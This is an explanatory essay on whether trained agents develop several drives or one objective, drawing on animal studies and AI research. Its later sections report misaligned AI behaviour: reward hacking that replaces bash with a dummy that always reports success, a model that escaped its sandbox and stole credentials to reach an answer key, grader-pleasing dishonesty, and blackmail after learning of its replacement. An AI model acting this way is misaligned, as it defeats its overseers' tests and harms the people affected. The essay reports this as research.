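A common scale should settle a conflict, but sometimes an animal gets stuck. Suppose a rat has received both food and shocks at the end of an alley. The psychologist Neal Miller modelled such cases by assuming that the urges to approach and to avoid both grow as the animal gets closer, and that avoidance grows faster. Let d be the distance to the food, the strength of approach 10 − d, and the strength of avoidance 14 − 3d:

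| Distance | Approach | Avoidance | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | moves closer |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | moves closer |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | stalls |
| 1 | 9 | 11 | backs away |

The two lines cross where 10 − d = 14 − 3d, at a distance of 2. The rat approaches when it is further away than that and retreats when it is closer, so it ends up hovering around that point. Letting the stronger drive take over completely doesn't stop the hovering, because a different drive is stronger on each side.

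Making the rat hungrier doesn't necessarily help either. If approach rises to 12 − d, the rat stalls closer to the food, at a distance of 1, but the conflict is more intense because both urges have a strength of 11 instead of 8. The rat reaches the food only when approach rises above 14 − d.

A planner would instead compare the food with the shock once, before setting off, and then either go all the way or stay where it was. The rat stalls because each drive responds to how close the food is now, not to what the other drive will do a step later.

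However, hovering at a distance doesn't prove that two drives are in conflict. Someone who sits two metres from a campfire may be at the most comfortable temperature. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to change one drive at a time, or look for wavering that a person at the ideal distance wouldn't show.

People also find it hard to learn about something that is both good and bad. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* describes experiments in which some options appeared both in choices about winning and in choices about avoiding losses. Learning from punishment interfered with learning from reward, and people explored more.

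### When approaching is the wrong response

In other conflicts, the animal wants only one thing, but its reflexes move it the wrong way. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Whenever the chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a chick that started one metre away could catch it by running two metres forward. For the other 20, the cup moved twice as far as the chick. From the same starting distance, running one metre forward would leave the cup two metres away, but walking one metre backwards would bring it beside the chick.

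The chicks whose cup moved half as far did well. The others mostly kept running at the food and driving it away, as we would expect from a Pavlovian pull towards food. But the chicks had already learned that walking up to the familiar cup led to food, so some of their persistence may have come from habit rather than an inherited reflex.

Small children make a similar mistake. Sotala describes a test called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays and gets the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, even though they understand they will then get only two.

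*Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012) looked for the same pull in adults. *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* uses the same task with small changes and explains how the task works. Each trial begins with one of four abstract pictures. Two call for a response and two call for doing nothing. Within each pair, the right choice brings a reward after one picture and avoids a punishment after the other. Nobody tells the volunteers which picture is which, and the right choice doesn't work every time, so they have to learn by trial and error.

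Guitart-Masip and colleagues found that people learned to act for a reward much more easily than they learned to hold still for one. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* repeated the task with three groups, two of which took drugs that affect dopamine or serotonin. These are the success rates in the placebo group:

| | To win | To avoid losing |
|---|---|---|
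| Act | 96% | 78% |
| Do nothing | 54% | 86% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The volunteers were able to hold still, because they did it well when it prevented a loss. They had trouble holding still only when it earned a reward.

In a small model, knowing more can make this worse. Suppose a person who sees a certain picture wins 70 per cent of the time if they do nothing and 30 per cent if they press, so doing nothing is worth 0.7 and pressing 0.3. The model adds a Pavlovian bonus to pressing, equal to 0.6 times the value of the picture. At first the person doesn't know the picture is good, so the bonus is zero. Once they have learned to do nothing, the picture is worth 0.7, and pressing scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72. They start pressing again, even though they have learned the correct value of both actions.

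The effect depends on how the task presents the reward. In *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping*, people had to stop an action they had already begun and switch to another, and reward and punishment had almost identical effects. The paper attributes the difference from Guitart-Masip's results to the pictures in Guitart-Masip's task, which showed at the start of each trial which outcome was at stake. This test had no such pictures. That fits the Pavlovian account, because without a picture that stands for reward, nothing sets off the response.

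In all these cases, one system has the right answer but another controls behavior. A trained network could have the same problem if particular inputs directly triggered some of its responses while the rest of the network reasoned about what to do.

### One learner for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) found that conflict between drives can also help an agent learn. The agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent had to keep four internal levels, one per resource, near 5. The levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent could see only the squares around it, so it had to move about to find the resources. It had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

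Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs. One was a single network that learned from Keramati and Gutkin's reward, with n = 4 and m = 2, so all four needs were combined into one number. The other had four smaller networks, each of which received the same input as the single network but was rewarded for only one need. The agent added up the four networks' Q values for each direction and chose the direction with the highest total, like the animal that took the middle path. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable weights. The researchers tuned the discount rate to suit the single network, so that setting didn't favour the four-network design.

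The single network needed a long period of random movement at the start, and did better the longer this lasted, up to 10,000 steps. With almost no random movement, the four networks did as well as the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the networks made the agent explore instead. When hunger takes the agent to the food, the network responsible for water also learns about a part of the grid that it would never have steered the agent to.

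Halfway through the agents' lives, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above any value the networks had encountered. The four-network agents kept the other three levels steady, but the single-network agents became much worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

The second result may be due more to the reward than to the number of learners. A level of 20 is 15 above its set point. By the published formula, the combined distance is then at least √(15⁴) = 225, and moving another level from 1 unit away to its set point reduces this by only about 0.002. Before the change, the same improvement would have earned 1 if the other levels were at their set points. So the single network got almost no reward for meeting its other three needs. Each of the four networks had its own reward, so three of them were unaffected. A single network whose reward was a simple sum of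 the four needs might have done much better, but the 2022 comparison doesn't include one.

The longer follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested more environments and found that agents with a learner for each need also coped better as the number of needs grew. It attributes this to the extra exploration and to more efficient internal representations.

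Adding up Q values can fail because each learner calculates its values as if it alone will choose every later action. For example, an agent might reach a fork where one path leads to food worth 10, the other leads to water worth 10, and taking either path closes the other for good. With a discount rate of 0.9, the food learner values waiting one step at 9, on the assumption that the agent will go for the food next, and the water learner also values it at 9, on the assumption that the agent will go for the water. The totals are 10 for each path and 18 for waiting, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. A single learner trained on the combined reward would value waiting at only 9, since the agent can get only one of the two, and would take a path immediately. Dulberg's grid mostly avoids this problem because its resources never ran out and no choice closed off another.

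These experiments show that separate drives can be useful to an agent with several needs, so evolution could favor them. But the researchers divided the agent into four learners, each with its own reward. A language model usually has one network and one reward for each attempt, so its training doesn't impose that division. It is unclear whether conflicts would also push separate drives to merge.

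### A model that keeps writing the wrong answer

A language model has shown something that looks like the conflicts in chicks and people. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer to a problem but repeatedly wrote another. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in the model's system card (2026), its report on tests of the model.

In the card's main example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It correctly works out that the area is 24 but writes 48. It notices the mistake, corrects it and then writes 48 again. It complains, partly in capital letters, that it keeps writing 48 by accident, and suggests that a demon has possessed it. It then derives 24 once more but gives 48 as its final answer.

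Anthropic often saw this on problems graded against a wrong answer. Here the grader had given a higher reward for 48. Under the policy-gradient rule, each of those rewards would have strengthened whatever led the model to write 48 on this problem. Rewards on other problems, most of them presumably graded correctly, would have strengthened the careful arithmetic that leads to 24. Anthropic inferred a conflict between a memorised answer and correct reasoning.

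Researchers can break a network's activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to something recognisable, and trace which ones contributed to an output. The paper also traced the 48 back to a feature for saying "48", which was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes a network's internal activity in words, described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. This is fairly good evidence that the model recalled the wrong answer rather than making an arithmetic mistake.

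In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic revised the explanation. Wrong grading could not explain every case, because thrashing also occurred with things like variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarises the card's examples, describes one in which the model keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault" instead of "UseDefaultIfEmpty". Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause the problem. It estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, around 70 per cent less often than with Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, but sometimes stops and returns an empty answer.

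Other explanations are possible for at least parts of the behaviour. The memory of 48 might come from pretraining, if the text included the triangle problem and a wrong solution. In that case reward may have strengthened the response but didn't create it. Language models also tend to repeat what they have just written, so each 48 could make the next one more likely. This might explain why the model has so much trouble stopping, but not why the feature was active before the model had written anything.

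A memorised response explains the whole sequence more simply than another possibility, that the model was guessing which answer the grader would reward. The model does write at one point that it will accept 48 and move on, and a reward-seeker that had learned to expect a reward for the wrong answer would have a reason to give it. But such a model would have no obvious reason to keep correcting itself first.

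The distress is harder to interpret. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged activity over 40 cases and found that representations of stubbornness and outrage rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of calm and contentment showed the opposite pattern. Since the change began with the first mistake, these representations are more likely to be a response to the conflict than its original cause, though they could still affect how long it lasts. The model may have learned the outbursts from people who wrote about making the same typing error again and again.

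If the tendency to write the memorised answer counts as a drive at all, it is an extremely narrow one, since it favours writing one number after one problem. It is more like the Pavlovian pull towards pressing a button than like hunger. The case also differs from that of the rat in the alley, because nothing suggests that the model was weighing two outcomes it valued. Its reasoning supported 24 throughout, and something else determined which number it wrote.

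Two tests would help show what that was. Researchers could suppress the feature for saying "48". If the thrashing stopped, that would show that the feature causes it. They could also give the same problem to a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. If that copy already tended to answer 48, the response came from pretraining. If it didn't, the mistaken reward probably produced it.

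## What have trained agents been found to pursue?

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built real agents with the same problem as Hubinger's imaginary agent, which learned to head for red doors. They trained each agent in environments where a proxy appeared together with the source of reward, then moved it to environments where the two were separated and observed which one it followed.

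### Running past the coin

One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin brings a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right and going for the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

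The coin still had some influence on the trained agent, which missed it less often than would an agent that couldn't see the coin and only bumped into it by accident. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a coin in a random place, agents missed far fewer coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coins lay anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and that agent could find coins anywhere. Slightly more varied training would likewise rid the tidying robot of its attraction to blue walls.

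The CoinRun result shows that an agent can become skilful at earning a reward without coming to pursue the thing that earned it. The result doesn't help decide whether agents acquire many drives or one objective, because the training levels contained little else for the agent to become attached to.

The agent's estimates of value did not match its behaviour. The training method used an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of each situation so that outcomes can be judged better or worse than expected. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor went straight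 through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to go right, although both learned from the same reward. This is only weak evidence that agents acquire many drives, because the critic doesn't choose moves and the two proxies never competed. But it is a reason to be cautious about any theory that treats stored value as the cause of behaviour, since someone who relied on this system's values would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

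### Hoarding keys

In another game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. It gets a reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it already carried.

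*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. When keys are scarce, each one opens a chest, so an agent that values keys for their own sake loses very little reward. When chests are scarce, seven of the ten keys are useless. If each useless key takes five steps to collect and the discount rate is 0.99, collecting all seven first delays a chest by 35 steps and cuts its value by about 30 per cent.

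The attraction to keys looks like an acquired drive, because training produced it even though nobody rewarded collecting keys. In the hungry–thirsty experiment, by contrast, the researchers put the penalty for thirst into the reward themselves. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the attraction arises partly because agents succeed at collecting keys more often than at opening chests.

The agent still opened chests, so it was not attracted only to keys. This suggests more than one drive, though a single objective that scores both keys and chests would produce much the same behaviour.

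### Is going right a goal or a habit?

To examine whether an agent that always runs right has a goal, Langosco and colleagues used a method from Laurent Orseau. It estimates how likely it is that a path comes from a mover pursuing some destination, rather than one following a fixed rule that nobody optimised for anything. They tried it on sample paths in a small grid. The method gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that the mover was pursuing a destination when it went to where the goal used to be, and about 7 per cent when it had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else.

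The method therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a memorised sequence of moves. But a reflex that involves no planning would pass the test too if it brought the mover to the same place from anywhere. The calculation also requires a list of every goal the mover might have, and such a list is rarely possible outside a tiny grid.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside an agent instead. They took a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere and studied 5,239 mazes in which the way to the cheese and the way to the corner parted at some square. The network got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. (Langosco's team had also trained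 an agent with the cheese always in the very corner, and that one ignored cheese elsewhere.)

Three distances helped predict whether the network would go to the cheese: the distance from the corner to the cheese, and the walking and straight-line distances to the cheese from the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would be wrong in 28.6 per cent of mazes, and using the distances cut this to 17.6 per cent. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for walking distance. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away but a twenty-step walk, and an agent that simply planned the shortest route would respond only to the walking distance.

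Mini and colleagues studied 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that works like a coarse map of the maze, and in eleven of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these eleven channels with those the network produced for another maze. This changed the network's most likely move in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

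Then they set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value, and the network often went to the matching spot in the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Even editing all eleven channels worked less well than moving the real cheese, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

The researchers also recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that difference from the activity while the network ran made it less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there. Making both changes at once produced both effects, with no sign that they interfered. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it less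 likely to go to the corner.

Among the small agents, this is the best evidence for several drives, because context affects which one the agent follows, and researchers can weaken one or strengthen the other separately. But there are only two drives, and a network that added the pull of the cheese and the pull of the corner on one scale might behave in much the same way.

The edits also narrow the dispute about habits. Changing one number could not redirect a list of memorised moves to a new place, so the network must represent a location and use it. But a fixed rule of approaching whatever the channels mark would be enough to produce this behaviour, and such a rule is closer to a Pavlovian response than to a plan.

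### Language models that learn to cheat

With language models, researchers mostly study *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how it gets reward instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might write one that reports success and exits before the tests can run. To understand the model's drives, we need to know what else changes when it learns to do this.

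In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced its method at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic first told a model about several cheats, either in its instructions or by training it further on invented articles and blog posts about them. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks where those cheats worked, taken from its real training runs.

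The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to getting code to pass. It sabotaged work, cooperated with people who had malicious aims, and faked agreement with its training. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describe this spread of misbehavior as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's tests. They list three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training instructions to allow the cheating.

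Under the last remedy, the model still cheats and still gets rewarded for it. If permission stops the misbehaviour from spreading, the spread probably came from what cheating implied about the model, such as that it breaks rules, and not from the reward alone. Sabotage earned nothing in those tests, so the wider misbehaviour doesn't reflect a drive for reward and looks more like one broad change of character.

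*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reports, however, that Anthropic's researchers also produced a model that cared about reward hacking when coding but behaved well in ordinary chat. A model with a mixture of drives would behave this way if one drive were active only in a certain context.

Golechha and colleagues wanted to know whether the result held outside Anthropic, so they used four openly available models and public programming problems. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the knowledge came only from about 70,000 invented documents, two of the four did. These are the rates of misbehaviour for those two, each trained twice:

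| Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The four tests in the table make up almost all of the average, so the other two must have been close to zero. A model with a thoroughly bad character should misbehave on most of the tests, but much of the total here comes from one test. Some of the misbehaviour also didn't come from reward. In two of the four models, the documents about cheating raised the average before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not found with its own model.

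In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported training two openly available models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, without the documents. They used a wide range of flawed coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It also learned to replace bash, the program that runs commands on the computer, with a dummy that always reports success. This defeated tests that the researchers had thought it would have to tackle individually.

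Both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi occasionally failed one test, which it had also failed before training. The researchers then added an instruction, in the strongest terms, never to cheat. They hoped to make the model worse by teaching it that it was the kind of system that disobeys. Cheating fell for a while and then returned, but scores on the six tests stayed near zero.

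Both models cheated more than before on unfamiliar tasks, especially ones that resembled their training, but they tended to try the first trick they thought of and then stop. In one task, a model could have searched the computer's files for the one that calculated its reward and exploited it. It seldom looked, but when it did, it exploited the file.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training gave the models a set of tricks and a slight inclination to use them, but no general drive to maximise reward. Among the experiments with language models, theirs provides the most direct evidence for many narrow drives. They caution that nearly all the tasks involved software, that the training may have been too short, and that a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged the models from exploring.

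It is not clear why the two studies differ so much. Anthropic's model might have learned from the documents to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with other bad traits. But Anthropic also saw the effect when it described the cheats only in the instructions. GPT-OSS and Kimi can misbehave broadly, since both did so after the researchers trained them to imitate bad examples. One reader of the study says that several people had tried to produce the effect with reinforcement learning, failed and never published. If so, the effect may be less common than the published experiments suggest.

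### How a reward for one personality spread goblins

OpenAI accidentally found a much more harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more after GPT-5.1 launched, mostly as a metaphor. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". On average, the word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses.

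The company compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked. Nobody had intended this; the reward was for a playful style, and playful answers happened to mention goblins.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy, yet mentions of goblins also increased without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 40 to 80 per thousand Nerdy answers, they might also have doubled from 0.5 to 1 per thousand other answers. That rate is low, but there are far more of the other answers. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples for later training, reinforcing the habit. GPT-5.5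 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. Its training data also contained many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

This case supports the view that trained agents acquire many drives, if a fondness for a word counts as a drive. Such a fondness is the sort of minor motivation that Mallen and Shlegeris meant when they wrote about closing brackets. It is also hard to explain as reward-seeking, because a model that mentioned goblins to earn the Nerdy reward would have had no reason to mention them where that reward didn't apply.

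But the case fits poorly with the idea that context keeps drives apart. The habit began in one narrow context and spread beyond it, presumably because little in the rest of training discouraged occasional mentions of goblins. The later growth came partly from imitation, so reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain it.

### Good scores for their own sake

Current models also regularly try to score well by doing things nobody asked for. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples of writing expected answers straight into a program, training on the test set and playing down problems. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

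OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as reinforcement learning made them more capable. This doesn't have to mean cheating. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* quotes a finding from the same research that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over that stretch of training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured models' actions, because a model can think about a grader without acting for its approval. The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. For each copy, another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. They tested versions of o3 saved at several points in its training, before any safety training, and later versions tended to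 side with the grader more. When neither authority was the grader, the model's preferences between the two stayed small and changed much less over training.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then can't finish the task without it. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief made little difference to how honestly the early version behaved.

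Højmark and colleagues tested two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, the same models that Yudelson and Ivanov started from. Their study is the strongest evidence so far for a single broad motive, because the same inclination affected both coding style and honesty. It is also relevant to the toolkit explanation. One test compared two equivalent ways of writing a repeated step in a program. The gap between the two copies of GPT-OSS, in the grader's favour, grew from 33 percentage points before the reward-hacking training to 86 after it. Kimi changed far less.

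Learning a set of cheats would not explain how GPT-OSS chose between equivalent styles, so it must have learned something more general. Perhaps it learned to follow a grader's wishes when it knew them but not to seek them out when it didn't, which would fit both sets of results.

Anthropic has since deliberately produced a more extreme case. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew it could hack. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. But the trained model seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have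 earned more reward.

The model also showed no sign of wanting anything beyond the task, such as its own survival. The discussion in *RL creates split personas* includes a description of a reward-hacking Opus model that did not cover for copies of itself when its job was to catch their cheating. This is evidence against the copies sharing a hidden long-term goal. The model therefore behaved as if it had one objective within graded tasks, but when all its behaviour is considered, this objective looked like a single powerful drive that only some contexts activate.

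*RL creates split personas* proposes another explanation: reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in each context, including that persona's beliefs. On this account, no single character is trying to please graders. Suppose a coding task that rewards cheating raises two weights from 0 to 0.2, one that favours cheating in general and one that favours it only in tasks like this. Four other kinds of task, in which cheating fails, then each lower the general weight by 0.05, which returns it to zero but leaves the coding weight at 0.2. The model now cheats more in coding and behaves as before everywhere else.

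Beliefs can change in the same way. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a software package on the real internet would be an attack. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that certified its connections. If a model has often earned reward by deciding that a situation isn't real, and never by deciding that it is, training will favour the first conclusion whether or not it is true. A persona of this kind resembles the fear program that Cosmides and Tooby describe, since one context changes goals, attention and how evidence is interpreted together.

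This account reports no new experiments, and its author admits that it doesn't readily explain why models talk more about graders as training goes on. One suggestion is that "the grader would want this" has become an all-purpose excuse, but the author gives only about a 30 per cent chance that such excuses explain the observed behaviour. A reply points out that models also reason about graders when they have nothing to excuse, and that this seems to raise their reward. In the account's favour, someone could train a model to give one-word answers whenever a prompt mentions bananas, and it would be odd to say that the model does this because it believes in a grader who likes short answers about bananas.

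People who accept that models seek good scores still disagree about why. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says current models probably want to please the grader for its own sake, though it expects a continuous range between that and pleasing the grader for some further purpose. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one researcher who examined o3's reasoning thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". The second position is safer for o3, because a model that wanted to protect some other aim would also side with the grader, and Højmark's measurement, by design, doesn't distinguish the two motives.

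The predictions of the split-persona and single-motive accounts should differ most for unfamiliar tasks with an obvious grader. A model with one general motive would look for whatever that grader rewards, while a model with many personas would do so only if the task resembled one where this had been rewarded. Yudelson and Ivanov's models mostly behaved as the split-persona account predicts, and Anthropic's deliberately trained reward-seeker behaved more like a model with a single motive. *Physics of RL* would predict such a difference if Anthropic's training was more varied, since variety strengthens a general motive more than local skills. But Anthropic also used a different model and a great deal of training, either of which could explain the difference.

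## What do emotion representations do inside language models?

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and it is easier to predict what someone will write next if you can tell that they are angry or afraid. Learning to predict text can therefore lead a model to represent emotions before it has received any reward. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect what the model does. They call this "functional emotions", a term that doesn't imply the model feels anything.

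### Extracting an emotion vector

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. This produced about 205,000 stories. The researchers fed them back into the model and recorded its internal activity, skipping the first 49 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each story because the emotion might not be clear yet. The *emotion vector* for fear is the average activity over the fear stories minus the average over the stories for all the emotions.

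A layer's activity consists of thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If they average 5 and 2 in fear stories, and 3 and 2 across stories about all emotions, the fear vector is (2, 0). The more a new passage raises the first number, the more strongly it activates the vector. *Steering* towards fear means adding to the first number while the model runs.

The vectors could also pick up features of the stories unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which it varied, and removed those directions from the vectors.

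They then ran the model on large collections of other documents, and each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also changed single numbers in otherwise identical messages. In one example, a user said they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the reported dose was dangerous than when it was safe, so it was responding to the danger rather than the user's stated mood.

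The 171 vectors differ most along a direction that separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Positions along it correlate with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Positions along another direction correlate with ratings of *arousal*, or intensity, at 0.66. The researchers don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might give a similar arrangement.

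### What the vectors do to preferences

To see whether the vectors are related to preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and had Claude choose between every two of them, in both orders. They used the 4,032 choices to give each activity an *Elo score*. Elo scores come from chess, where a player gains points by winning, and gains more by beating a stronger opponent. On the usual scale, the difference between two scores gives the chance that A beats B:

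P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 400 points gives a 91 per cent chance. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the vectors' activity while it read the description. The "blissful" vector's activity correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74.

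To test for cause and effect, the researchers split the activities into two equal groups and steered the model only while it read those in one group. Steering towards "blissful" raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had equal scores beforehand, the steered one would then win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also tended to shift it most.

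We would expect this result if the vectors contributed to Q, the estimated value of choosing an option. But the added activity was half as large as a layer's typical activity, and adding that much hostility while the model reads a description may change how it interprets the description. Claude also never had to carry out the activities it chose.

The link between pleasantness and preference may not hold in other models either. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites a similar analysis from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Across the models in that analysis, emotion activity on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with pleasantness at only −0.14 to 0.22.

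### Blackmail and impossible tasks

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes two experiments on misbehaviour. In the first, Claude plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time across a set of such scenarios, but the released version rarely does.

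The "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleading emails. It became active again when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Its activation returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

Steering showed that the vector affected the model's behavior. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) give the rates for "desperate" and "calm" in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* Williams (2026) adds the results for "happy" and "sad" in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosopher's review of the evidence.

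| Steering | Effect on blackmail |
|---|---|
| towards "desperate" and away from "calm" | rises from 22% to 72% |
| towards "calm" and away from "desperate" | falls to 0% |
| moderately towards "angry" | rises |
| strongly towards "angry" | the model tells the whole company about the affair |
| away from "nervous" | rises |
| towards "happy" | falls |
| towards "sad" | falls |

An angry model that exposes the affair can no longer use it as a threat, so more anger doesn't necessarily mean more blackmail. A less nervous model may hesitate less.

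The other experiment gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that would give wrong answers on lists without that property. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when Claude considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

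Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less often. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, and the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and celebrated when the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning was composed and showed no emotion. Using emotion as a warning signal therefore requires more than reading the model's text.

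### Emotion vectors in other models

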